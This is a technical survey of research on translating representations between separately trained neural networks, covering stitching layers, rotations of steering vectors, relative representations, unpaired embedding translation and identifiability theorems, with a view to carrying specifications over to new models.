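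*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) gives a short proof for the case where the same matrix M appears on both sides, so that ReLU(Mx) = M ReLU(x) for every x. Let mᵢ be the i-th column of M. If x has a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere, the condition becomes ReLU(mᵢ) = mᵢ, so M has no negative entries. If x also has a −1 in place j, the condition becomes ReLU(mᵢ − mⱼ) = mᵢ, so mⱼ must be zero wherever mᵢ is positive. No row can therefore have two positive entries, which leaves only reordering and positive scaling.

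Murphy and Brostow also prove that rotations and uniform scaling are the only permitted changes for a residual stream read through RMSNorm, with the learned gains absorbed. A non-uniform stretch lengthens some vectors more than others, so RMSNorm divides them by different amounts, and no single matrix can undo that for all of them.

These results concern one network at a time, so researchers still have to test whether two separately trained networks differ only by a permitted change of coordinates.

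### Which maps trained networks need

Godfrey and colleagues restricted the stitching layer to permutations with positive scaling. They trained five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights, which averaged 91.3 per cent accuracy, and stitched 32 pairs of them at their ReLU layers. Unrestricted linear stitching layers came close to the original accuracy. The restricted ones lost appreciably more, but less than 10 percentage points at all but one of these layers. Reordering and rescaling the neurons therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the difference between these networks.

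Parameter count alone does not explain the restricted layers' success. Rank-one matrices, which reduce the whole representation to a single number before expanding it again, have nearly twice as many parameters but performed much worse. The result also depends on the architecture. Penalties were higher in a narrower 20-layer residual network, especially inside the residual blocks, where the theory does not apply. They were also large in a vision transformer, as Godfrey and colleagues expected, because its encoder blocks do not end in an activation function.

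Kapoor and colleagues found the same divide with a different test. They mapped representations between separately trained copies of four convolutional networks, then measured the correlation between the mapped and actual representations on held-out images. Linear maps were only modestly better than rotations. Permutations did worse, but still reached correlations of 0.29 to 0.80 across the layers of VGG19, a network trained on ImageNet. Randomly rotating one copy lowered the range to between 0.17 and 0.56, which suggests that the original axes partly matched across training runs. Vision transformers showed no comparable effect.

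The earliest of these comparisons found less agreement between single neurons. *Convergent Learning* (2015) reported that groups of neurons in different networks span similar low-dimensional spaces, but that the networks do not share the specific axes. *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks* (2018) reported that rotations align separately trained convolutional networks well, but work less well for ResNet18.

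In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) directly measured the error that remained after translation. The table shows the average distance between translated and actual representations, as a fraction of the diameter of the representation space. The rotations they used could also change the overall scale.

| Two training runs of | Permutation | Rotation | Linear |
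|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, a language model | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| ResNet-18, an image classifier | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

Replacing the permutation with a rotation gives 78 per cent of the improvement that a linear map gives for Pythia, and 85 per cent for ResNet-18. But even the linear map leaves a sizeable error, particularly for ResNet-18.

Under strict conditions, a good linear fit implies a match between neurons. Yamins and Nayebi prove that if affine maps connect two ReLU networks exactly at two adjacent layers, the neurons in use at the earlier layer must match one to one, up to rescaling. A neuron is in use if its value before the ReLU is positive for some of the task's inputs and negative for others, and its output affects the next layer. This is again because ReLU treats each coordinate separately. If the axes were misaligned before the ReLU, the two representations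 would no longer be related by an affine map after it. Yamins and Nayebi also derive a version for approximate matches.

### Rotating the directions that control a model's output

Murphy and Brostow's main experiments, from November 2026, ask whether models also differ by a rotation in how their internal states affect their outputs. They assign each word a vector at a chosen layer, pointing in the direction that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word:

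1. Take the word's output vector u, which the model multiplies with its final representation to score the word.
2. Compute the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how small changes at the chosen layer affect the final representation. Average it over many positions and passages of text to get a matrix J.
3. Calculate v = Jᵀu.

Adding a small vector δ at the chosen layer then raises the word's score by about v·δ on average, before the model's final normalisation.

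Murphy and Brostow computed these vectors for 1,456 words in 23 language models from five families, with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. Within each model they measured the angles between the words' vectors, then compared the patterns across models with a version of CKA that gives unrelated patterns a score of about 0. Agreement between models from different families rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 in late layers. Shuffling the words lowered it to 0.002. Part of the agreement comes from the vocabulary, since the output vectors alone reached 0.64. When they kept the trained output vectors but gave the layers random weights, agreement was 0.57, so the trained layers contributed about 0.21.

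For the causal test, Murphy and Brostow used 17 of the models in 56 pairs, each with a source and a receiver from different families. They fitted a rotation on 6,000 words, used it to map the vectors of 300 other words from the source to the receiver, and added each mapped vector to the receiver's residual stream. A vector for "dog" should make "dog" more likely, and it should also raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". They therefore compared how the mapped vector and the receiver's own vector changed the probabilities of 2,499 other words.

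With the rotation, the rank correlation between the two sets of changes was 0.78 at middle layers and 0.72 at late ones, compared with 0.85 and 0.78 with a ridge map. The 92 per cent reported for the rotation is the ratio of these correlations, not the share of the steering effect that it transferred. At late layers, both maps raised the log-probability of the intended word by 17.6 nats. Most of the ridge map's advantage on the other words came from rescaling. When Murphy and Brostow evened out the variance along each model's own axes before fitting the rotation, and restored the receiver's scale afterwards, the correlations rose to 0.84 and 0.77.

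Two models can behave differently even when the translation between them is good. When two models from different families each used their own vector for the same word, the side effects correlated at only 0.44 to 0.51. Even a perfect map would not remove this difference, which matters for any specification that depends on what else changes when a concept becomes stronger.

The same method transferred words from language models to vision models, including Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images, and SDXL, which generates images from text. Murphy and Brostow also tested 19 image classifiers trained without text, whose classes they matched to words only afterward. The table compares the two kinds of map with the receiver's own vector, each at the strength chosen for it.

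| Receiver and measure | Rotation | Ridge | Receiver's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL names the new object | 87% | 84% | 99% |
| SDXL draws the new object | 55% | 66% | 89% |
| Image classifiers: rise in the target class's relative score | 3.10 nats | 3.68 nats | 13.5 nats |
| Language models steered from classifiers: rise in the word's relative score | 3.11 nats | 3.66 nats | 15.7 nats |

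In Qwen3-VL, the effect depended on where in the image the vector was added. When the model was shown two photographs of a dog side by side, and a vector for "elephant" minus "dog" was added to one half, it typically reported an elephant in that half alone. Across all the objects tested, this worked 92 per cent of the time. The comparison with ridge is less clear than it looks in the table, because the vector was added at a higher strength for the rotation. At the strength chosen for most of the ridge maps, ridge scored 85 per cent and the rotation 72 per cent.

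The results for the text-free classifiers are weaker. A rise of 3.10 nats multiplies the odds of the target class by about twenty, but it is less than a quarter of the rise from the classifier's own vector. About two thirds of the rise also went to closely related classes, so the map transferred the general kind of object better than the exact one. This limits its use for specifications that must distinguish one breed of dog from another.

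The rotation achieved 98 per cent of the ridge map's effect on held-out actions in transfer between video classifiers, including between transformers and a convolutional network. The agreement did not extend to DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from images without labels. Their representations resembled those of language models, but their output-directed vectors agreed with those of language models less well than in versions with random layers.

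### The cost of freedom

Even a linear map can be too flexible if it is fitted on too few inputs. If the source has a width of 4,096 and the fit uses 4,000 inputs whose representations are linearly independent, a linear map can reproduce any 4,000 target vectors exactly, including random ones. Yao and colleagues cite the corresponding result for similarity measures, which is that a measure unaffected by any invertible linear map cannot distinguish between two such representations. Testing the map on new inputs reveals the problem, because a map that has only memorised its targets will fail on inputs it was not fitted on.

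For a nonlinear map with enough capacity, new inputs are not a sufficient test. Suppose the source gives every input a different representation, which even an untrained network can do. The map could recover the input x from s(x) and then run its own copy of the receiver's early layers:

S(s(x)) = r(x) for every x

This translation would be perfect even on new inputs, though the source contributed only a record of the input. Its success would show only that the source distinguishes all the inputs that the receiver distinguishes. Real maps fall well short of this extreme, but the problem grows with their capacity, and it also arises when researchers use nonlinear maps in causal tests.

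Controls such as the untrained source that Bansal and colleagues used can rule out some explanations. Murphy and Brostow instead fitted a rotation on wrongly paired words. It transferred essentially none of the steering, so not every rotation between the two spaces would have worked.

Suppose a specification depends on whether an animal is injured, and the new network does not compute this. A powerful map T might compute it from details that remain in the representation, so that U∘T gives the right values, but the new network's own decisions still would not depend on whether the animal is injured. T would also be another learned model that could fail in unfamiliar situations, so someone would have to check it as carefully as the network itself.

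### Naming the transformation group

In September 2026, Yao and colleagues argued that a claim about representations is incomplete until it states which transformations count as mere changes of description. They require these transformations to form a group, meaning that one can combine or reverse them without leaving the set. Three common choices form a hierarchy:

- Isometries are rotations, reflections and shifts. They preserve distances.
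- Similarities also allow uniform scaling. They preserve angles and ratios of distances.
- Invertible affine maps also allow stretching and shearing. They preserve facts such as whether points lie on a line, but not angles or distances.

A claim that networks converge on the same representation can be nearly trivial or nearly impossible to satisfy, depending on which maps between representations are allowed. Agreement on a small sample is almost automatic if any invertible linear map is allowed, but networks with different widths and training objectives will generally fail to match if only isometries are. Common measures such as CKA correspond to similarity transformations, which lie in between. Some studies state which group of maps they use. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) chooses rotations and reflections over permutations because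 they remove more of the arbitrary differences while still preserving distances.

The architecture also restricts the choice. In a transformer's attention layer, a query vector q and a key vector k affect the result only through their product q·k. In the standard design, multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix Λ and all keys by the inverse of its transpose leaves every product unchanged. But the angle between two keys may change, so it is not a property of the function the network computes. Yao and colleagues give the example of KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys according to the angles between them. It could discard different tokens in two networks that compute the same function.

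One objection is that training produces one particular set of weights, and the geometry of those weights is a fact about that network regardless of what other weights might have done. Yao and colleagues accept this but say researchers must show that the geometry is stable across training runs before drawing wider conclusions from it.

When a map transfers a goal from one network to another, how the goal is specified determines which group of transformations is acceptable. A linear probe gives the same scores after any invertible affine change of coordinates, provided its weights and offset change to match. A rule that a state must lie within a fixed distance of an approved example keeps its meaning only under isometries. If the map has to stretch some directions, the rule first needs a new distance measure that accounts for the stretch.

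## Relative representations and translation without a trained stitch

Every map described so far has to be fitted to a particular pair of networks before the receiver can use the source's representations. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, avoid this fitting by replacing each input's coordinates with its similarities to a fixed set of anchors. Two networks that arrange their inputs at the same angles then produce the same similarities, whatever their original coordinates.

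### Similarities to shared anchors

The idea came from autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. When Moschella and colleagues trained one several times on images of handwritten digits, each run arranged the digits in nearly the same pattern but rotated or flipped it differently. They therefore assume that retraining a network changes its representations but preserves the angles between them.

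In the steps below, the encoder E is the part of a network before the cut, and the decoder is the part after it.

1. Choose K anchors a₁, …, a_K, usually from the training data.
2. Run the encoder on the anchors and on the input x.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between E(x) and each E(aⱼ), where cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖).
4. List the results in a fixed order. This list is the relative representation r(x).
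5. Train a decoder that takes r(x) as its input instead of E(x).
6. To swap in another encoder, compute r(x) from that encoder's own representations of x and the anchors, and pass it to the same decoder with no further training.

Since r(x) always has K entries, the encoders can have different widths.

Suppose an encoder represents two anchors as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an input as (0.6, 0.8). The table shows what happens to the input's similarities to the anchors if a second encoder produces transformed versions of these three vectors.

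| Change | Anchors | Input | Similarities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60, 0.80 |
| Quarter turn | (0, 1), (−1, 0) | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.60, 0.80 |
| Everything tripled | (3, 0), (0, 3) | (1.8, 2.4) | 0.60, 0.80 |
| First axis doubled | (2, 0), (0, 1) | (1.2, 0.8) | 0.83, 0.55 |
| Shifted by (1, 0) | (2, 0), (1, 1) | (1.6, 0.8) | 0.89, 0.95 |

Rotation and uniform scaling don't change the similarities to the anchors. Subtracting the average representation removes a shift, and Moschella and colleagues note that many networks already centre their representations. A stretch is harder to deal with. Doubling the first axis changes the input's most similar anchor from the second to the first, so a specification that labels each state by its most similar anchor would give the input a different label.

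Relative representations also discard some information. The points (0.6, 0.8) and (6, 8) have the same similarities to every anchor, because cosine similarity ignores length. With (1, 0) as the only anchor, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) both become 0.6, so no decoder can distinguish them.

In principle, a specification could replace the decoder. It could be written once in terms of similarities to anchors and then applied to any later network that can process those anchors. An existing specification in the old network's coordinates would first have to be rewritten or retrained in this form.

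### Swapping encoders

Moschella and colleagues first compared two sets of English word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, on about 20,000 words, using 300 random words as anchors. In the original coordinates, the two vectors for the same word had an average cosine similarity of about zero. In relative coordinates it was 0.86, and a word's closest match in the other set was usually the word itself. The ten nearest neighbours agreed less well, with an overlap (shared neighbours as a fraction of all distinct neighbours) of 34 per cent in one direction and 39 per cent in the other. The 2022 paper describes these figures as the share of neighbourhoods that match exactly. Maiorca's doctoral thesis, *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, corrects this to an average overlap, so roughly half of a word's ten neighbours were the same on average.

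They then trained text classifiers on the relative representations of one language model and swapped in those of another. The models were ELECTRA, RoBERTa and two versions of BERT. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Relative, own encoder | Relative, swapped encoder | Original coordinates, swapped encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question (TREC) | 88.1 | 75.9 | 21.5 |
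| Topic (DBpedia) | 97.4 | 80.5 | 7.0 |
| Product reviews, good or bad | 85.1 | 72.4 | 49.6 |
| Product reviews, star rating | 48.9 | 33.2 | 19.0 |

The swaps performed far better than chance but lost 12 to 17 points. The DBpedia result also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 21 points.

Anchors can also be pairs of different inputs with the same meaning. Moschella and colleagues trained a classifier on English reviews and then replaced its encoder with encoders for other languages, using English reviews and their machine translations as anchors. The classifier scored 90.1 on English, 82.8 on Spanish, 78.5 on French and 65.7 on Japanese. Using parallel sentences from Wikipedia as anchors instead lowered the Spanish score by 4 points and the French score by 8, and left the Japanese score about the same, so the anchors did not have to resemble the reviews.

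The image results suggest that swapping encoders harms fine distinctions most. When a smaller vision transformer replaced the one a classifier was trained on, the score fell from 91.9 to 84.3 on a task with 20 broad categories, and from 78.9 to 48.3 on ImageNet, which has a thousand categories. Murphy and Brostow's steering of image classifiers had the same weakness.

### How many anchors, and which

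More anchors preserve more of the original representation. In tests with a frozen encoder, accuracy rose steadily as Moschella and colleagues added anchors. When they trained the encoder and decoder together, extra anchors did not always help, and training sometimes collapsed. Among their image encoders, only RexNet had more dimensions than there were anchors, and decoders trained on it lost the most performance when the encoder was swapped. Their scores on the 20-category task fell from 80.2 to between 53 and 60.

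How the anchors were chosen mattered less. Choosing them at random gave results comparable to choosing points far apart, points near the centres of clusters, or frequent words, though choosing points far apart gave the best agreement between neighbours.

### Estimating the map directly

Relative representations don't require fitting a map, but they do require a decoder trained to accept them, which most existing networks lack. *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* (Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses the anchors to estimate a map from one original space to the other. The receiving network's existing layers can then process the output. The map can also account for stretching between the spaces, which relative representations cannot.

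They padded the narrower representation with zeros, rescaled every coordinate to zero mean and unit variance on the anchors, and fitted the map. They compared an affine map fitted by gradient descent, a linear map fitted by least squares, and the Procrustes rotation. The number of anchors was close to the width of the representations. The table shows average classification scores, out of 1, over all combinations of encoder and classifier.

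| Dataset | Own encoder | Relative | Affine | Linear | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100, all 100 classes | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| MNIST digits | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| TREC questions | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| DBpedia topics | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

Direct maps recovered most of what relative representations had lost. The linear map probably scored lower because it overfitted the small number of anchors. It was also sensitive to how the vectors were normalised. Its score on MNIST dropped from 0.89 to 0.61 when Maiorca and colleagues scaled each vector to unit length instead of standardising the coordinates, while the rotation's score barely changed.

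Lähner and Moeller (2023), in *On the Direct Alignment of Latent Spaces*, found a different ranking with autoencoders, where the receiver must reconstruct the whole image. With 100-dimensional representations of digits and 300 anchors, the reconstruction error was 0.478 after a linear map and 0.517 after a rigid one (a rotation and a shift), compared with 0.473 for the receiver's own encoder. A small nonlinear network had an error of at least 0.589, because it generalised poorly from so few anchors. In one setting, a single autoencoder accounted for most of the rigid map's errors, so the assumption that training runs differ by a rotation can fail for one run even when it holds for most.

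The two rankings are compatible. A classifier needs each input to fall on the correct side of a boundary, which a rotation may achieve even if some directions have the wrong scale. Reconstruction and specifications with a fixed threshold depend on the scale as well.

Lähner and Moeller also transferred representations of clothing images between a convolutional autoencoder and one without convolutions. With 200 anchors, the linear map's error was about three times the receiving model's error with its own encoder. Relative representations with a newly trained decoder did much worse than the linear map, but Lähner and Moeller suspect a bug in their code. They also describe the method as using Euclidean distances, whereas Moschella and colleagues used cosines. Their comparison is therefore weak evidence against relative representations.

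In a thesis defended in January 2026, Maiorca treats the anchors as the essential part of both methods. He calls relative representations "parallel", because each network is compared only with its own anchors, and direct maps "coupled", because fitting one requires both networks' anchors together. The parallel approach scales better to many models. Ten networks need ten sets of anchor representations, but translating directly from each network to every other needs 90 maps. The coupled approach, however, can use existing decoders.

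The thesis also describes a way to combine them. Let the rows of A and B be the anchors in the source's and receiver's coordinates, scaled to unit length. If x is a source representation, also of unit length, its relative representation is r = Ax. The receiver's pseudoinverse turns this back into ordinary coordinates:

y ≈ B⁺r = B⁺Ax

This requires no new decoder or fitted map. Classifiers scored 3 to 20 points lower this way than with their own encoders, partly because the similarities had already lost information.

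According to the thesis, the choice of pairs also reflects what the map is for. If photographs are paired with their captions, the map should preserve the subject across two media. If they are paired with the same scenes in the style of Van Gogh, the map should change the style. Anyone who transfers a specification makes a similar choice, since the anchors determine which situations count as the same. The thesis offers no theory that predicts which networks will align. It says the methods should fail for networks trained on unrelated subjects, but does not test this.

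### Translation without paired examples

All of these methods need inputs that both networks have processed, or pairs of inputs known to have the same meaning. Someone replacing one network with another can usually run both and collect as many pairs as they want. If only the old network's stored representations survive, there may be no pairs.

Lähner and Moeller tried to avoid needing exact pairs by using each class's average representation as an anchor. This worked about as well as random anchors in two dimensions but worse in higher dimensions, because the ten digit classes provide only ten anchors. Repeatedly matching each point to its nearest neighbour of the same class made the results worse.

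Word vectors had been easier to align. As *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) recounts, researchers had found that a rotation relates word vectors from different languages, and that they could compute it without any translated pairs. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended this to text embeddings, which represent a whole passage as one vector. In its scenario, an attacker has stolen a database of embeddings but has neither the texts nor the model that produced the embeddings.

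Their method, vec2vec, rests on a strong form of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that increasingly capable models converge on a shared representation of the world. Jha and colleagues claim that when networks are trained with the same objective on the same kind of data, such as text, their representations become similar enough that one can learn to translate between them without any paired examples, even if the architectures and training sets differ.

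Vec2vec has an input network for each embedding space (A₁ and A₂), a shared network T, and an output network for each space (B₁ and B₂). The two translations are

F₁ = B₂∘T∘A₁,  F₂ = B₁∘T∘A₂

Training combines four kinds of loss:

- The adversarial loss uses discriminators, which are networks trained to tell translated embeddings from genuine ones. The translator learns to fool them. Other discriminators do the same in the shared space.
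- The reconstruction loss penalises changes to an embedding that passes through the shared space and back to its own.
- The cycle-consistency loss, ‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖² + ‖F₁(F₂(y)) − y‖², penalises changes after a round trip through the other space.
- The vector space preservation loss keeps the similarities between embeddings consistent after translation.

None of these losses compares a translation with the correct answer, so they cannot rule out every wrong one. Suppose both models place four texts at (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). A translator that flips the first axis produces the right set of points, returns each point to its start after a round trip, and preserves every similarity. It does as well as the correct translator on all four losses, yet it swaps the first two texts. If the first axis ran from harmful to harmless, a specification read through this translator would swap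 those two labels. Vec2vec can succeed only if real embeddings are irregular enough to lack such symmetries.

Jha and colleagues trained each vec2vec translator for text embeddings on two separate sets of a million passages from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers. They checked how often the translated vector was closest to the correct one among 8,192 candidates. Six of the 20 translations were between models with the same architecture, whose embeddings matched almost perfectly before any translation. In the other 14, the untranslated embeddings matched no better than chance, but vec2vec found the correct vector 82 to 100 per cent of the time.

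Performance depended heavily on the kind of text. The table shows results for two translators, both trained on Natural Questions. There were only 800 candidates for the tweets.

| Translation | Test text | Cosine similarity to the correct vector | Correct vector ranked first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | Natural Questions | 0.80 | 99% | 1.2 |
| | Tweets | 0.74 | 99% | 1.1 |
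| | Medical records | 0.74 | 60% | 23 |
| GTR to E5 | Natural Questions | 0.83 | 84% | 2.9 |
| | Tweets | 0.80 | 53% | 13 |
| | Medical records | 0.82 | 1% | 1,414 |

For GTR to E5, the cosine similarity was almost the same on medical records as on Natural Questions, although the translator could no longer tell one record from another. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, offers part of the explanation. The average embedding makes up about 30 to 70 per cent of a typical vector's length, and the differences between texts are in the rest of the vector. For vectors of length one, a translator that always returned the direction of this average would therefore have an average cosine similarity of about 0.3 to 0.7.

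Jha and colleagues also tested whether a translation preserves particular facts. They picked the label whose embedding in the receiver was closest to the translated embedding, which is much like applying a specification to a translated state. On the topics of tweets, this worked about as well as with the receiver's own embeddings. On medical records, they counted a success if any of the ten closest disease descriptions was correct. Between models with different architectures, the success rate was 9 to 36 per cent, compared with 76 to 100 per cent for the receiver's own embeddings. Translation was usually better than no translation and could still leak private information, but it would be far too unreliable for reading a goal.

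Vec2vec is also difficult to train. Jha and colleagues had to run it from several starting points and keep the best result. In tests on one pair of models, removing the cycle-consistency loss or the vector space preservation loss reduced accuracy from 91 per cent to zero. Using 10,000 embeddings from the source instead of a million gave an accuracy of 1 per cent, and using 50,000 gave 81 per cent. Accuracy in translating to and from CLIP, a model trained on images and text, ranged from zero to 72 per cent.

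### Finding anchors in unpaired data

Dar replaced the adversarial training with a search for anchors:

1. Group each model's embeddings into 20 clusters and find their centres.
2. Compute the similarities between the centres within each model, giving the tables S and S′. Choose the pairing π of clusters that makes Σ SᵢⱼS′_π(i)π(j) largest.
3. Use the paired centres as anchors and compute relative representations. Repeat the process 30 times and join the results, so that a few bad pairings do little harm.
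4. Pair each source embedding with the average of the 50 receiver embeddings whose relative representations are most similar, and fit a rotation to these pairs.
5. Translate the source embeddings, match them to their new neighbours and refit, many times over.

The final map is linear and close to a rotation. It ranked the correct vector first 96 to 100 per cent of the time for all 20 translations, including 98 per cent for GTR to E5. One run used about 26,000 sentences from each model and took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, compared with one to seven days on a GPU for vec2vec. The method occasionally found a worse map for one pair, GTE and GTR, but that map was still right about 90 per cent of the time.

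Dar's success suggests that vec2vec's difficulties on Natural Questions came from its training, not the embeddings. But Dar drew both sets of sentences from Natural Questions and tested on the same collection. A method without pairs still depends on the two networks having been given similar mixtures of inputs, or the clusters may not correspond. If the old network's stored representations came from a hospital and the new network's from a warehouse, the method could match clusters that have nothing in common.

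Researchers also disagree about how much geometry models share. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that network width and depth inflate common similarity scores. After correcting for this, it still finds that models converge on which inputs are close neighbours, but finds little evidence that their overall geometry converges. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that some larger-scale relations converge too, though the trend weakens as the test requires closer agreement on distances. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that this larger-scale measure mostly repeats information about nearest neighbours. They also show that the correction used in *Revisiting* can remove signs of global convergence, and conclude that the question is open.

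Relative representations require networks to agree on more than which inputs are neighbours, because most randomly chosen anchors lie far from any given input. The dispute, however, is about trends across many models. For two particular networks with shared inputs, one can directly measure how closely their similarities to the anchors agree.

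## Why a simple map between networks might exist

A simple map exists between a network and a rotated copy of itself because the two differ only by a change of coordinates. Networks from separate training runs could in principle organise their inputs in unrelated ways, so a simple map between them needs another explanation. Two bodies of theory give conditions under which some map must exist. Researchers have also measured how similar real networks are, though they disagree about what the scores mean.

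### Networks with identical outputs

Most classifiers and language models end in the same way. The network computes a final representation f(x) of its input, and each possible output y, such as a class or a token, has a learned output vector g(y). The product f(x)·g(y) is the output's score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), summed over all outputs y′

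Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two such networks assign the same probability to every output for every input, an invertible linear map connects their final representations. The two representations must have the same width M, but the layers below can have any architecture. The proof is short:

1. Take two outputs, y and y′. The ratio of their probabilities is the same in both networks, and the sum in the denominator cancels.
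2. Taking logarithms gives (g₁(y) − g₁(y′))·f₁(x) = (g₂(y) − g₂(y′))·f₂(x), where the subscripts mark the two networks.
3. Repeat this for M pairs of outputs and make the differences the columns of two square matrices, so that L₁ᵀf₁(x) = L₂ᵀf₂(x).
4. If both matrices are invertible, f₁(x) = (L₁ᵀ)⁻¹L₂ᵀf₂(x). The matrix on the right is the same for every input.

Step 4 works only if the output vectors differ from one another in M independent directions, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. A language model easily meets this condition because it has tens of thousands of tokens and a much smaller width. A ten-class classifier with a 512-dimensional final representation fails it, because ten output vectors have at most nine independent differences. The classifier's outputs therefore don't constrain the representation in the other 503 dimensions.

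When the theorem applies, every probe on one network's final representation has an exact counterpart on the other's. This includes probes for concepts that never appear in the outputs, such as whether an animal is injured. But the theorem covers only the final representation, and most probes and steering vectors work on earlier layers.

Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear combinations of each network's coordinates that correlate most strongly. An average correlation of 1 means a linear map connects the two representations exactly. Correlations between the models were much stronger at the last layer than at the three earlier layers tested. In image models trained without labels, the correlation rose with the amount of training data and the number of hidden units.

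### Networks with similar outputs

Separately trained networks never have exactly the same outputs. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) asked in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* whether nearly equal outputs imply a nearly linear relation between the networks' representations. They found that the answer depends on how one measures the closeness of the outputs.

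The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the log-ratio of two networks' probabilities, weighted by the first network's probabilities. Unlikely outputs therefore count for little. Suppose one network gives a photograph the probabilities 0.9989 for dog, 0.001 for truck and 0.0001 for ship, and a second network swaps the last two. The divergence is only about 0.002 nats, but the log-ratio of truck to ship changes from 2.3 to −2.3, and the proof above depends on these log-ratios. Making both small probabilities a hundred times smaller reduces the divergence a hundredfold but leaves each network's truck-to-ship log-ratio unchanged.

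Nielsen and colleagues used this weakness in a proof. They constructed a network whose inputs form clusters, one for each label, and a second network with the same clusters in a different arrangement. In both networks, each cluster lies near its own output vector, so the networks agree on the most likely label but rank the other labels differently. Lengthening the output vectors makes both networks more confident. As their length increased from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation between the representations never exceeded 0.001.

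They found a milder version of this in trained networks. Two ResNet-18 classifiers with two-dimensional final representations had almost equal test losses on CIFAR-10, 1.19 and 1.18. One placed the truck cluster between automobiles and ships, and the other placed it between automobiles and horses. The average canonical correlation between their representations was 0.55. But their outputs also differed, with a divergence of 1.13, so this pair shows only that equal performance does not guarantee similar representations. It does not show that networks with nearly equal outputs can have dissimilar representations. Two dimensions is also far fewer than usual, and in tests on artificial data, networks with wider hidden layers had more similar representations.

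A stricter measure of output similarity restores the guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare the logits directly, after subtracting each input's average logit:

d² = average over x of ‖u₁(x) − u₂(x)‖²

Here u₁(x) and u₂(x) are the two networks' lists of logits for x. An error in an unlikely output now counts as much as the same error in a likely one. They prove that the average canonical correlation is at least 1 − d²/(Mμ), where μ is the variance of the first network's logits along the weakest of the M directions in which they vary. A similar bound limits how much a linearly readable concept can degrade. This second bound is loose for concepts whose probe directions barely affect the logits, so it guarantees little for a specification that depends on such a concept.

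If no probability falls below some minimum τ, a small KL divergence implies a small logit distance d, but only through the bound d² ≤ (4(log τ)²/τ) × KL. With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor multiplying the KL divergence is at least 23 million.

The difference matters in distillation, where a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. Nielsen and colleagues trained teachers on bird images labelled with one of 33 classes and one of 33 attribute values, such as the colour of the crest. Students trained to minimise KL divergence matched or exceeded the teachers' accuracy on the classes, but linear probes on their representations predicted the attribute barely better than chance (about 3 per cent). Students trained on the logits had somewhat lower class accuracy, but the better of two versions came within 17 percentage points of the teachers on the attribute.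 A specification that depends on crest colour could therefore fail after distillation even if the student matches the teacher's class accuracy.

Nobody has extended these results to earlier layers. Doing so would require a version of Roeder and colleagues' theorem for intermediate representations, which the 2025 paper describes as an open problem.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell approach the question without assuming a particular architecture. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different latent variables, which are quantities an agent infers without observing them directly. The agents also agree on how to divide the observations into parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent is natural if it satisfies two conditions:

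- Mediation: given the latent, X₁ provides no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines the latent, and so does X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately satisfies both conditions when X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two distant regions. An agent can determine the temperature from either region, and once it knows the temperature, it can learn almost nothing about the positions of molecules in one region from those in the other.

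The main theorem is that if the first agent's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent the second agent uses to mediate between the same parts, X₁ and X₂. The second agent's latent must contain all the information that X₁ and X₂ share. This shared information includes the first agent's latent, which is available from either part alone, so the second agent's latent must determine it. The result also holds approximately, with errors measured in bits.

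No condition weaker than redundancy gives the same guarantee. The second agent could use X₁ itself as its latent, because X₁ trivially explains everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. The first agent's latent would then be a function of the second's only if it could be computed from X₁ alone. By the same argument, it must also be computable from X₂ alone, and these two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

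This theorem would help de Blanc's agent, which wanted to keep a region at a certain temperature. If the agent replaced its classical model with a quantum one that made the same predictions, and the new model's latents still mediated between parts of the region, those latents would determine the temperature. By contrast, if an animal's wound is visible on only one leg in a photograph, the rest of the photograph does not reveal it, so injury is not redundant across those two parts. A map might still preserve information about the injury, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

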